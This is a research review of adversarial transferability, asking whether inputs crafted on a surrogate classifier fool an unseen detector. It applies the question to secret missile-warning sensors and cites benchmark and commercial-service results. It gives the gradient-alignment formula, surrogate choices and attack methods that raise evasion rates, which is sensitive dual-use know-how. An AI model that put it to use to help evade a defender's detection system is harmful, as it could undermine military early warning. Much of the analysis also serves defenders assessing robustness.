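The best precedent for one side using another's open physics comes from radar. In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a book on how edges scatter radio waves. Earlier methods were accurate for broad surfaces but not for edges. The US Air Force translated the book in 1971. A few years later Denys Overholser, a mathematician at the Skunk Works, Lockheed's secret design shop, used Ufimtsev's theory in a program to predict an aircraft's radar echo from its shape. Ben Rich, who ran the Skunk Works, recounts in his 1994 memoir, *Skunk Works*, how this work led to the F-117, the first operational stealth aircraft.

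Lockheed's use of Ufimtsev's theory strongly supports the idea that open equations can be good enough for real signature design. The theory was general, and Lockheed needed no Soviet code or data to apply it.

The F-117 gives much weaker support for surrogate-based evasion. Lockheed's program predicted a property of Lockheed's own aircraft, so engineers could point a radar at a model and compare the echo with the prediction. The builder of a surrogate detector has no such test, because the surrogate has to predict the defender's response. Lockheed also had little need to know how Soviet software sorted echoes, because the F-117 reduced the echo itself, much as a spammer might delete a sales word. Decoys are a closer parallel, because engineers do design them against a defense's way of sorting objects.

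A weak radar echo can still be detected. In March 1999 a Yugoslav air-defense crew shot down an F-117 stealth aircraft with a missile system from the 1960s.

### Seeing a signal and classifying it

A sensor detects something if the signal exceeds a threshold, so outsiders can make large errors and still predict detection correctly when the signal is far from that threshold. Tracy and Wright's first signal estimate for the newer satellites was about 60 times the assumed threshold, so their conclusion held even though the estimate was up to 17 times higher than Candler and Leyva's. For the older satellites, Tracy and Wright's estimate was only about twice the threshold, and a ninefold difference reversed the answer.

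An accurate physical model can predict what a sensor measures, but not how the defender's classifier labels the measurements. Suppose a sensor measures two quantities, x and y. One detector reports an attack when x + y is above 10, and another when 2x is above 10. A source with x = 6 and y = 6 triggers both. If y falls to 3, x + y is 9 and 2x is still 12, so only the second detector reports an attack, even though the source is still clearly visible to both. An outsider who predicted x and y perfectly would still need to know which rule the defender uses.

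A sensor's detection rule is sometimes public or easy to guess. Forden and colleagues describe how the Defense Support Program's software removed the slowly changing part of the background, kept whatever exceeded a set threshold, and compared each signal with scans taken just before and after, since a missile moves and most natural sources hardly do. Engineers chose those steps for physical reasons, so an outsider who knows the physics could arrive at something similar. An outsider could not derive a learned classifier's rule this way, because it would also depend on secret training examples.

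Forden and colleagues note that Russia processes its satellite data on the ground, so it can keep a very detailed record of the Earth's infrared background, a database they call enviable. Such a record could supply the harmless examples for training a learned detector. Outsiders could infer from public data rates that Russia was able to collect it, but not what it contains.

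## Why would an input that fools one model fool another?

Evasion designed on a surrogate transfers if the same change to the input also pushes the defender's detector towards a wrong answer, far enough to flip its decision. The two detectors do not have to match everywhere. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives a formula for how far such a change pushes the defender's detector.

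### The transfer formula

The formula uses a model's loss and its input gradient. The loss is a number that measures how far the model's answer is from the correct label, so an adversary wants to raise it. The input gradient lists, for each feature of the input, how fast the loss rises as that feature increases. It can be pictured as an arrow that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest and is longer when the rise is steeper.

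In the steps below, g is the gradient of the target (the model the adversary wants to fool), s is the surrogate's gradient, |g| and |s| are their lengths, and e is the size of the change to the input.

1. For a small change d, the target's loss rises by about d · g. This means multiplying each feature's change by the target's gradient for that feature and adding up the products.
2. The adversary cannot see g, so it picks the change of size e that raises the surrogate's loss the most. That change points along the surrogate's gradient: d = e × s / |s|.
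3. Putting this change into step 1 gives a rise of e × (s · g) / |s|.
4. The product s · g equals |s| × |g| × cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two arrows. The surrogate's length cancels out, which leaves:

rise in the target's loss ≈ e × |g| × cos θ

The cosine is the gradient alignment of the two models. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they point in opposing directions. An adversary with full knowledge of the target would use g itself, giving a cosine of 1 and a rise of e × |g|, the largest possible for a change of that size. The alignment is therefore the fraction of that maximum achieved by a change designed on the surrogate.

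The length of the surrogate's gradient has dropped out. How easily the surrogate can be fooled therefore says nothing about the target.

### A worked example

Suppose the target's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. The adversary can make a change of size 0.1, and the target's decision flips if its loss rises by 0.4.

| Gradient the adversary uses | Change to the input | Cosine with the target | Rise in the target's loss | Decision flips? |
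|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), the target's own | (0.06, 0.08) | 1 | 0.50 | Yes |
| (4, 3) | (0.08, 0.06) | 0.96 | 0.48 | Yes |
| (5, 0) | (0.10, 0) | 0.60 | 0.30 | No |
| (4, −3) | (0.08, −0.06) | 0 | 0 | No |

Of the three surrogates, only (4, 3) works. The lowest cosine that would succeed here is 0.4 / (0.1 × 5), or 0.8.

A larger change can make up for poor alignment. A change designed on the surrogate with gradient (5, 0) would succeed if its size were about 0.13 instead of 0.1, but one designed on the surrogate with gradient (4, −3) would fail at any size for which the formula holds.

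Two models can agree on every ordinary input and still have very different gradients. Suppose two measurements always rise together during a launch, and one detector uses only the first while another uses only the second. They make the same decisions on every recorded launch, but their gradients are at right angles, so a change that hides the first measurement doesn't affect the second detector.

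### Tests on digits and malware

Demontis and colleagues tested three measures. Two of them, the length of the target's gradient and its alignment with the surrogate's gradient, come from the formula. The third is the variability of the surrogate's loss, which they estimated by training the surrogate several times on different samples from the same source and measuring how much its loss at a given input varied. If the loss varies a lot, an adversarial example may exploit a quirk of one training sample, which a model trained on another sample is unlikely to share.

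An adversary can estimate the variability from its own data. It cannot measure the other two without the target.

The main experiment used images of handwritten eights and nines. In each of ten repetitions, the researchers trained the target and the surrogate on separate sets of 5,900 images and altered another 1,000 to test transfer. They trained the surrogate without any of the target's answers, so the attack required no queries to the target. They used six learning methods, including neural networks, linear classifiers and random forests (which combine many decision trees), with a simple and a complex version of each.

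Within each method that could be attacked directly, the simple version had smaller gradients and was harder to fool. Attacks built on surrogates whose gradients aligned better with the target's came closer to the effect of a white-box attack. Attacks built on simple surrogates also transferred better on average, because the surrogates' loss varied less from one training sample to another. This held even for surrogates trained on only a fifth of the images.

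The researchers repeated the work on about 125,000 Android apps, some 5,000 of them malicious. They described each app by which of 5,000 features it had, such as the permissions it requests. The attack could add up to 30 features to a malicious app but remove none, so that the app would still work. The main findings held, except that random forests resisted the attacks much better than they had on digits. The missile problem has a similar constraint, because an altered missile still has to fly.

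Demontis and colleagues also used photos of famous faces, but only to study poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, so those results are not evidence about evasion.

The digit experiment is close to the best case for a surrogate because both models learned from one collection, in the same image format and with labels from the same source. In missile warning, the equivalent would be two teams drawing separate runs from one simulator and labeling them by the same rules. The defender's secret recordings, estimates and labels make the real case harder, and the digit experiment does not measure how much harder.

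### What the defender can change

The defender can limit every adversary, whatever surrogate it builds, by shortening its own detector's gradient. If the gradient in the worked example shrank from (3, 4) to (1.5, 2), its length would be 2.5, and even an adversary with full knowledge of the detector could raise the loss by only 0.25, less than the 0.4 it needs.

The gain is real only if the required rise stays the same. Dividing all of a detector's scores by two would halve both the gradient and the required rise, without making evasion harder. The detector's protection depends on the required rise divided by the gradient, which is roughly the distance from the input to the decision boundary. In the example, this ratio increases from 0.08 to 0.16 after the change.

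Demontis and colleagues advise defenders to choose simpler models and regularize them strongly, which means adding a training penalty that discourages abrupt changes in the output. They warn that a model can become too simple to do its job. Gradient length cannot rank different kinds of model by how easily they are fooled. In the digit tests, the complex logistic classifier had the longest gradients but was not the easiest to fool.

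Models with very many input features often have large gradients, because the effects of tiny changes to each feature add up. Fooling a model with few inputs takes more obvious changes. A detector that classifies a handful of physical measurements might therefore be harder to fool with subtle changes than one that works on whole infrared images.

Robust models are usually somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) compares an undefended image classifier with a more robust one. If all errors are equally bad, the robust model is better only if at least about 7.1 percent of inputs are adversarial. Almost all inputs to a missile-warning detector are ordinary, but a missed attack is far worse than most errors, so the break-even share would be different there.

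Goodfellow also describes gradient masking, a false protection in which a defense makes the gradient useless to an attacker without moving the decision boundary. This stops white-box attacks that follow the gradient, but adversarial examples from another model still work. A defender that measured only its own detector's gradients could mistake masking for safety.

Tests with image networks show that a target's training can affect how often attacks transfer to it. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) attacked targets that had gone through adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples with correct labels. This training makes a model smoother, meaning that its gradient changes less between inputs. Attacks made on an ordinary surrogate fooled targets with strong adversarial training 22 percent of the time and targets with mild adversarial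 training 51 percent of the time. They fooled targets trained in four other common ways 69 to 79 percent of the time.

But inputs designed on a surrogate given the same strong adversarial training fooled the strongly trained target 70 percent of the time. Much of the target's apparent protection therefore came from a mismatch between surrogate and target. A defender would lose that part of the protection if the adversary guessed how the detector was trained.

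A defender can also run several detectors and hope that no single change to the input fools them all. *TRS* (2021), a paper on such ensembles, proves that low gradient alignment between the members is not enough to guarantee low transfer, and that the models must also be smooth. Without smoothness, two decision boundaries can lie almost on top of each other even when the gradients are at right angles nearly everywhere, so a change that crosses one boundary may cross both.

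### Fragile features in the data

The formula doesn't explain why separately trained models should have similar gradients. Goodfellow illustrates the reason in a simple case, with two linear classifiers trained to tell threes from sevens on different subsets of the same images. The classifiers learned similar weights, so an image that fools one is likely to fool the other.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers a more general explanation based on the data. In the paper, a feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is robust if the correlation survives small hostile changes to the input, and non-robust, or fragile, if such changes can reverse it. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, including patterns people cannot see. Models trained on the same kind of data would therefore learn many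 of the same fragile features, and a change that reverses them would fool all of these models. The sign-off "regards" in the spam-filter example is one such feature.

To test the idea, the researchers altered ordinary images slightly until a standard model misclassified each one, then labeled each image with the wrong class the model had assigned. To a person, the new training set looked mislabeled throughout. They trained new models on it and tested them on unaltered, correctly labeled images.

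| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small photos in ten classes) | Accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, wrong labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, wrong labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10 percent on CIFAR-10. The new models must have learned something real from the alterations that also applied to ordinary photos.

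The researchers then trained five network designs on a relabeled set of this kind. The designs that learned more from it were also fooled more often by the original model's adversarial examples. The explanation predicts this, but five designs are a small sample, and a design that learns better in general could score high on both measures for other reasons.

One objection, from Gabriel Goh, is that the alterations might leak some robust features into the set with random labels, which would explain part of the 63.3 percent. He found that this leak accounts for a small amount of accuracy. It cannot explain the result for the fixed rule, because under that rule the robust features point to the wrong class and should lower the score.

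Goh also showed that the formal definition of a fragile feature is too loose, since combining a robust feature with a useless one can produce a feature that meets it. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definitions do not exactly capture the intuitive idea, but reply that models could not have learned to classify ordinary images from features of that artificial kind.

For his objection, Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that do not use fragile features. They did not transfer, and a model could not learn to classify ordinary images from them. This supports the claim that transfer comes from shared features, but it also shows that some adversarial examples exploit a peculiarity of one model. The objection matters most for surrogates, because an adversary that fools its surrogate would not know from that alone which kind of example it had found.

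*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) questions the sharp division between fragile and robust features. It argues that the two are entangled, so alterations that look like noise are related to patterns people would recognize. *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) suggests that an altered image may also fool several models because it no longer resembles anything in the training data, and most models classify such images badly.

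If transfer comes from features in the data, an adversary needs data with the same fragile patterns as the defender's, and shared simulation codes could supply some of those patterns. If transfer comes from the input being unusual, the adversary has less need for the defender's data, but an unusual signature may also draw an analyst's attention.

### When the surrogate's training data shift

If shared data produce aligned gradients, changing one model's data should weaken the alignment. Zhang and colleagues proposed this hypothesis and tested it on two image collections. They altered the surrogate's training images or labels in several standard ways, left the target's training unchanged and measured the average cosine between the two models' gradients. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 for two network designs.

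| Surrogate's training | Cosine with an ordinary target |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.141 |
| Mild adversarial training | 0.139 |
| Random patches of each image blanked out | 0.103 |
| Labels softened, so that the correct class no longer counts fully | 0.047 |
| Patches from other images pasted in, labels mixed to match | 0.036 |
| Pairs of images blended, labels mixed to match | 0.035 |

Alterations that touched the labels did the most damage, and in missile warning the defender's labels are secret.

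The attack success rate also fell. When each pixel value could change by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255, ordinary surrogates fooled the ordinary target 71 percent of the time. The rate was 28 percent with the strongest blending and 16 percent with the strongest pasting.

Alignment depended on whether the surrogate and the target were trained the same way. When the target was also trained on blended images, a surrogate with the same training reached a cosine of 0.160 with it, while an ordinary surrogate reached only 0.038. An unusual training recipe would therefore lower alignment whether the defender or the adversary used it.

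All of these shifts are artificial variations on a single collection, and the two networks still learned the same ten classes from the same photos. Tests with separately collected data are harder. The results do support the direction of the effect, and they make it unlikely that the gradients would align if an adversary got the physics right and guessed the rest.

A cosine of 0.141 is well above the value of about 0.02 typical of two random directions in the space of CIFAR-10 images, which consist of 3,072 numbers each. The gradients of such models are also long compared with the distance to the decision boundary, so an input can transfer even if it has only a small share of the effect it would have if designed with full knowledge of the target model.

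### Where the linear approximation fails

The formula treats the slope of the target's loss as constant, which is generally accurate only close to the starting point because the slope can change farther away. Demontis and colleagues note that the formula can also hold for larger changes if the model is linear or only slightly curved.

If the gradient can change by at most b for each unit of distance, the formula's error for a change of size e is at most b × e² / 2. With b = 10 in the worked example, the error for a change of size 0.1 is at most 0.05, so the surrogate (4, 3) still succeeds, with a rise of at least 0.43. For a change of size 1, the error could be as large as 5, which is also the largest rise the formula allows, so the prediction is useless.

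Curvature can help or hurt the adversary. With b = 100, a change of 0.1 designed on the surrogate whose gradient is at right angles to the target's could still, in principle, raise the target's loss by 0.5 and succeed.

The measurements by Zhang and colleagues follow this pattern. For small changes to CIFAR-10 images, the correlation between gradient alignment and attack success rate was 0.86–0.92, depending on the target. For changes four times as large, it fell to 0.59–0.82, while the correlation between the surrogate's smoothness and attack success rate rose from 0.42–0.61 to 0.70–0.77. A smooth surrogate's gradient stays useful farther from the original image.

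The cosine between two models' gradients at the starting point is sometimes a poor predictor of transfer. An ordinary surrogate had a cosine of only 0.014 with a target that had learned from softened labels, yet inputs designed on the surrogate fooled such targets 72 percent of the time. The attacks in these tests take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one, so they can end up far from their initial direction. The alignment of two detectors at an unaltered signature would therefore be weak evidence for or against the transfer of a heavily altered one.

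Demontis and colleagues found that simpler, smoother surrogates transfer better, but Zhang and colleagues found that heavy adversarial training reverses this benefit, because it makes the surrogate only a little smoother while its gradients drift away from the target's. No single training method was best on both of the image collections Zhang and colleagues used, though surrogates that combined two methods generally did best on both.

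Demontis and colleagues mention a more direct violation of the formula. In earlier work on evasion, attacks designed on a surrogate sometimes did better than white-box attacks on the target. This is impossible under the linear approximation, since a cosine cannot exceed 1. It happens because a search on the target's rough loss surface can get stuck at a poor solution, while a search on a smoother surrogate can get past it.

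Some models, such as decision trees, have no gradient. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, so its output moves in jumps. In the digit tests, one tree decided between eight and nine by checking whether a single pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028 and flipped the answer. For this reason, changes computed on other kinds of model easily fooled random forests.

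The formula also assumes that an adversary can change every feature in any direction, but a rocket motor can be altered in far fewer ways than an image file. In the worked example, an adversary that could change only the first feature would raise the loss by just 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, even with full knowledge, and the attack would fail. Goodfellow calls the standard contest, in which any change up to a fixed size is allowed, a toy game for basic research and warns against treating it as a model of real security problems.

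### Bounds that do not assume a flat slope

Later theory replaces the approximation with guarantees that hold for curved models but depend on quantities that are hard to know. *TRS* gives a lower bound on the probability of transfer, C − k√(1 − S). Here S is the smallest cosine between the two models' gradients at any input, and C and k depend on the models' accuracy and smoothness and on how reliably the attack fools the surrogate. The bound rises with S, but because S is a worst case, one input with badly aligned gradients is enough to lower the bound for all inputs.

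*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) gives an upper limit on the target model's adversarial loss, a score that is low when an attack succeeds. The limit is the surrogate's score plus the largest gap between the two models' scores at points near the altered input. Suppose an attack succeeds when the score is below 0.5, and the surrogate's score is 0.2. If the gap is at most 0.1, the target's score is at most 0.3, so the attack is certain to transfer. If the gap could be as large as 2, the limit is 2.2, and the attack might not transfer.

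*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) extends this reasoning from one target to a range of possible targets, which better fits an adversary that does not know what the defender has built. An adversarial example that fools a varied set of surrogates will also do well on average against the possible targets if the two groups of models respond to adversarial examples in much the same way. An adversary could calculate how well its example does on its own surrogates, but it would have to guess how closely they resemble the secret detector.

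## How much does transfer fall when the training data differ?

On image benchmarks, adversarial examples made on a surrogate fool other models anywhere from a few percent of the time to almost always, even when all the models were trained on the same data. Different training data usually lower the rate, by an amount that depends on the attack method, how much the two models' tasks differ and how researchers define success.

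### The same training data, different networks

An adversary's easiest target is one trained on the same data as the surrogate. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared about a hundred published attack methods under the same rules. They altered 1,000 photos from an ImageNet-style collection, changing each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 255. For most methods the surrogate was ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which analyzes an image through small neighboring patches. The targets included VGG-16, another convolutional network, and a vision transformer, which compares patches from across the whole image.

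The table gives the attack success rates, in percent, for four methods that need only one surrogate.

| Method | ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | VGG-16 | Vision transformer | Network with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 | 40.0 |
| Basic, many small steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 | 39.7 |
| Many steps with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 40.6 |
| OPS, the best on average | 99.8 | 98.8 | 90.6 | 60.9 |

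The basic method, which takes many small steps, fooled its own surrogate almost every time but transferred worse than a single crude step, which fooled the surrogate only half the time. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, because the small steps exploit details specific to ResNet-50. Momentum, which smooths the direction of the steps, reduces the overfitting, and OPS, which combines many varied versions of the input, nearly removes it.

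The last column is harder to interpret because the benchmark counts every wrong answer as a success, including mistakes the network would have made on the unaltered photo. Three quite different methods all score about 40 percent there, so the network would probably have made most of those errors anyway.

An adversary that does not know the target's design can attack several surrogates at once. Wang and colleagues raised the momentum method's success rate on the vision transformer from 14.5 to 32.2 percent by using four convolutional networks together. OPS still reached much higher rates on the seven ordinary networks with one surrogate, so the choice of method mattered more than the number of surrogates.

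Wang and colleagues also found that several newer methods do no better than older ones and had looked better only because the papers introducing them compared them with weak competitors. The success rates in a method's original paper therefore deserve some suspicion. So do the high rates in the benchmark, because researchers developing a method can try out variants on its public networks, which nobody outside the defender's government can do with a secret detector.

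### Predicting one particular case

An adversary with one missile design cares about a single case, and an average over 1,000 photos can hide a lot of variation between cases. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021) tested whether an attacker could predict if a particular adversarial example would transfer. The researchers trained 102 networks of the same design on the same CIFAR-10 photos, varying only the random starting weights. They used two networks as surrogates and the other 100 as targets, and for each surrogate they made 100 adversarial examples from each of 100 photos.

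Examples from the first surrogate fooled 36 percent of the targets on average. Katzir and Elovici compared pairs of examples, one from each surrogate, made from the same photo with the same settings. The two examples had the same outcome 80 percent of the time, but mostly because both failed. When the researchers left out examples that fooled no target, agreement fell to 27 percent. A success predicted from one surrogate would therefore often have been predicted as a failure from the other, although the surrogates differed only by chance.

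They concluded that predicting transfer is "practically impossible" without full knowledge of the target. This goes too far, for two reasons.

First, their attack method moved each example just past the surrogate's decision boundary, so a slight shift in the boundary can undo it. The benchmark's methods use the whole permitted change and can push an example much farther. OPS succeeded 98.8 percent of the time on VGG-16, and at that rate it is easy to predict whether a single example will succeed.

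Second, an adversary could train 100 surrogates instead of one or two and count how many a given example fools. If the secret detector came from the same training recipe, that share would be a fair estimate of the chance of fooling it. An example that fooled 90 of the 100 would have roughly a 90 percent chance.

But the estimate holds only if the adversary is right about how the target was built. In another experiment, Katzir and Elovici made adversarial examples on a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits. The examples fooled 8 percent of 100 similar networks but 74 percent of 100 random forests. The correlation between an example's success on the networks and its success on the forests was only 0.24, so testing on one kind of model was a poor guide to the other. An adversary who tested only on the networks would have underestimated transfer to the forests, but with a different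 pair of models could just as easily overestimate it.

In the digit test, transfer also depended heavily on the starting image. The standard deviation of the transfer rate was 0.18 across all examples but averaged only 0.02 among examples made from the same image. Some images were easy to turn into examples that transferred, but most were not. A researcher can average over both kinds, but a state that wants to hide a particular missile has to start with that missile. The pattern was weaker on CIFAR-10, where the standard deviation was 0.45 overall and 0.19 among examples made from the same image, so the direction of the change to the image mattered more there.

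### Any wrong answer or a chosen one

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the specific wrong answer the attacker chose, such as labeling a photo of a dog as a teapot.

Attacks that aim for a chosen wrong answer transfer less often than attacks that accept any wrong answer. Among Katzir and Elovici's near-identical networks, the average rate was 23 percent for a chosen answer and 36 percent for any wrong answer. In the 2026 benchmark, OPS fooled the vision transformer 90.6 percent of the time but produced the chosen label only 13.0 percent of the time. L2T, which had the highest average rate for chosen labels, reached 41.5 percent on the vision transformer, compared with 63.2 percent for any wrong answer. On the network with adversarial training, its rate was 0.2 percent for the chosen label and 48.6 percent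 for any wrong answer.

For a detector with only two labels, attack and no attack, the difference disappears because only one wrong answer is possible. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested commercial services that label faces as male or female, and reported the two directions of error separately instead. On Baidu's service, the average attack made the service label 11.7 percent of altered male faces as female and 6.9 percent of altered female faces as male. On Alibaba's service the imbalance was reversed, at 4.9 and 8.2 percent.

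A warning detector can miss a launch or raise a false alarm, and evasion concerns only misses. The miss rate could be much lower than the overall error rate, especially if the defender had set the cutoff low to avoid misses.

Neither of the usual transfer rates can be used as the rate for a two-class detector. In a classifier with 1,000 labels, many labels are nearly alike, such as similar breeds of dog, so a small change to the input is often enough to cause some error. Getting the classifier to give one distant label is much harder. Evading a two-class detector could be as easy as causing any error or as hard as forcing a distant label, depending on how far launches lie from everything else the detector has learned.

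A detector might also have a label for each type of missile. If an altered signature made it mistake one type for another, the attack would count as an untargeted success on a benchmark, but the alarm would still sound. The adversary would need the detector to choose a harmless label, so the task is closer to a targeted attack with several acceptable answers.

### Varying the shared data and the shared classes

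Most early transfer experiments gave the surrogate and the target the same training data. Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, called this an unrealistic advantage for the attacker, because companies often describe their models but rarely share their labeled data. The attacker in their study never sees the target's outputs and does not know exactly which classes the target distinguishes.

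The researchers varied the share of training images that both models had seen, from none to all, and the share of classes that both had learned. To keep everything else constant, they trained each model on half of a collection and half of its classes, and gave both models the same network design. They measured success as the fall in the target's accuracy on the shared classes and repeated each combination five times.

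The reported results are mainly correlations. A correlation of 1 means that success rises steadily with overlap, 0 means no steady relation, and −1 means that success falls steadily as overlap rises. A correlation does not show how large the effect is, since a success rate that rose in even steps from 20 to 24 percent as overlap increased would have a correlation of 1.

| Image collection | Correlation of success with shared images | Correlation of success with shared classes |
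|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing, 10 classes) | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | −0.43 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet (100 classes) | 0.82 | 0.22 |

On the two larger collections, attacks succeeded more often when more images were shared, as expected. On CIFAR-10 the relation was reversed, and attacks did better with no shared images than with identical ones. Sharing classes helped the attacker on three collections and hurt it on CIFAR-100. Even on Mini-ImageNet, attacks did better with half the classes and three-quarters of the images shared than with any neighboring combination. Richards and colleagues offer no theory for these patterns.

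Outcomes varied more between runs when the models shared fewer classes, which was the most consistent result on the two larger collections. An attacker with little overlap might do well or badly and would have trouble telling which. Richards and colleagues point out that a careful attacker would have to plan for the low end of the range.

The experiment is limited as evidence about subtle evasion because the attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.3. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, that is almost five times the limit in the 2026 benchmark and would be plainly visible. Changes this large may also push an image so far from the training data that a model fails for that reason alone. The researchers suspect that their odd results come from a mixture of the two effects.

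Even with no shared images, their two training sets differed only mildly, because both came from one collection with one set of labeling rules, as in the digit tests by Demontis and colleagues.

Richards and colleagues also tried a modified attack that simulates the attacker's uncertainty about the target's classes. Its success depended smoothly on the fraction of images the two models had in common and hardly at all on the fraction of classes. They suggest that an attacker could run this version on the least favorable case, with no shared images and few shared classes, and treat the result as a lower limit on success. That limit may not hold if the target has a different design or learns from a different source of photos, because the two models share both in the simulated worst case.

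Limited computing also restricted the 2021 work. The researchers estimated that repeating the full study on ImageNet would take about 40,000 hours on a graphics processor, so they ran only part of it, once. A state could get that much computing without difficulty.

### When hardening hurts the defender

Adversarial training, or hardening, usually makes a model harder to fool. Richards and colleagues hardened both the surrogate and the target and repeated the attack on Mini-ImageNet. In most cases the hardened target did worse under attack than an unhardened one, by as much as 5.9 percentage points. The gap grew as the two models had fewer classes in common, but the proportion of shared images made almost no difference.

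Their explanation is that hardening can itself overfit. A model learns to resist the adversarial examples produced in its own training, but a surrogate with different classes produces a different kind.

Zhang and colleagues' later results seem to point the other way, since strong hardening protected their target well against ordinary surrogates, though much less against a surrogate hardened in the same way. In both studies, an attacker that also hardened its surrogate recovered much of the defender's gain. The studies differ on whether the defender kept any advantage. Zhang and colleagues' strongly hardened target kept some, because they left the classes the same and allowed much smaller changes.

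A defender who tested a hardened missile detector only against adversarial examples made against that detector could therefore overestimate its protection. The 5.9-point loss comes from one collection and one quick form of hardening, so it is better evidence that the defense can fail than of how much a defender would lose.

### The same labels with different pictures

An experiment in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability* (2020) comes closer to the situation of two states that both train a detector on "launches" but have different launches in mind. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues drew several smaller collections from ImageNet. Two of them, A and B, had 15 classes each and shared ten class names, but those ten classes contained different kinds of object. For example, "bird" included jays and magpies in A, and robins and chickadees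 in B. A and B had no images in common.

The researchers trained a surrogate and a target with different designs and allowed the same pixel changes as the 2026 benchmark. The table gives results for their strongest method, which makes an image resemble another class at several stages inside the surrogate and in its final output.

| Surrogate learned from | Target learned from | Any wrong answer | Chosen wrong answer |
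|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | 81.8% | 78.5% |
| A | B | 77.0% | 63.1% |
| A | A | 80.9% | 77.8% |
| B | A | 74.4% | 56.2% |
| All of ImageNet (1,000 classes) | B (15 classes) | 48.8% | 36.3% |
| A (15 classes) | All of ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 59.3% | 12.6% |

Changing the contents of the classes lowered the attack's success rate by only about 5 to 7 percentage points when any wrong answer counted, but by 15 to 22 points when the attacker had to produce a chosen one. The contrast was sharper with an older attack method. With a surrogate from A and a target from B, it caused slightly more errors than with matching data (37.8 percent against 33.5), but its success rate for the chosen label fell from 21.4 to 11.7 percent.

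Transfer fell more when the surrogate and target had different tasks than when they had different training images. A surrogate that distinguished 1,000 classes was a poor model of a target that distinguished 15, even though its training data included all of the target's. For missile warning, this means an adversary would gain from knowing how the defender divides events into classes, which the defender keeps secret.

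These results favor the surrogate-based attack more than those of Richards and colleagues, who studied much the same question. The two experiments used different attacks, limits on how much an image could change, and measures of success, so their numbers are not comparable. Both show that an attack can succeed when the two models share no training images. However, both of Inkawhich and colleagues' collections came from ImageNet, so both models learned from photos that the same people had gathered and labeled.

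Researchers have since tried to overcome differences in training data. The review part of Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark describes a method called ICE, which trains one surrogate to find weaknesses common to several datasets, and reports that it did substantially better than ordinary ways of varying the training images. It also describes a program trained on paintings and cartoons whose alterations fooled classifiers of ordinary photos. A current attacker would therefore probably do better than the 2020 and 2021 rates. Wang and colleagues did not rerun either data-overlap experiment with current methods, so their benchmark does not show how large the drop is now.

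### Tests on commercial systems

Commercial image services are the closest public counterpart to a secret detector, because companies such as Google and Amazon do not publish their models, training data or full lists of labels, so an outsider has to guess all three.

In a 2022 study, Mao and colleagues tested Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Alibaba's Aliyun. They built surrogates from about 5,000 ImageNet photos in ten classes and combined different networks, training methods and attack methods into 180 settings. They made 200 adversarial examples in each setting and sent each one to the four services only after finishing it. The table gives averages over the settings.

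| Service | Correct label lost | Surrogate's wrong label appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% |

The researchers say an inexperienced attacker who picked a setting at random could expect these averages. The choice of attack method alone changed the first rate by about 13 points between the best method and the worst. The two-class face test gave average rates of about 3 to 12 percent.

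Some laboratory findings did not hold on the commercial services. Demontis and colleagues had found that attacks transfer better from simple surrogates, but Mao and colleagues found that a surrogate of medium depth could beat both simpler and deeper ones. The two teams defined simplicity differently. Mao and colleagues used the number of layers and parameters, while Demontis and colleagues used how much the model's loss varied between training samples. No network design was consistently the best surrogate. Defenders also could not judge how well a service would resist the attacks from its accuracy on ordinary photos.

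Later attacks did far better. In 2022 Zhu and colleagues used one ResNet-50 surrogate to make Google's service label a hamster and an arctic fox as corn. *S⁴ST* (2024) describes a test on Google, Microsoft's Azure and Baidu with 500 examples per service, each with a chosen wrong label. On average, the services returned the chosen label for 69.6 percent of examples when the surrogate was a single ResNet-50, and for 91.7 percent when there were several surrogates. On Baidu, the researchers checked that unaltered photos never produced the chosen label.

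The test counted a success whenever the service's list of labels included the attacker's chosen label. Mao and colleagues had warned that such a service can return the correct label alongside the attacker's. This matters a great deal for missile warning, because a detector that reported "possible fire" alongside "possible launch" would still have detected the launch. The 91.7 percent is therefore the rate at which the attack added a false label, and the rate at which it removed the true one could be lower.

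In 2025, *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* reported the most recent of these tests, a small one that attacked Baidu Cloud with 60 photos and one surrogate. The new method beat its competitors by at least 5 percent on both the usual measure and a stricter one, which counts a success only if the correct label is missing from the service's top five answers. The researchers call the evidence preliminary. The 2026 benchmark covers 13 public models and no commercial service, and it lists more realistic settings among the open challenges.

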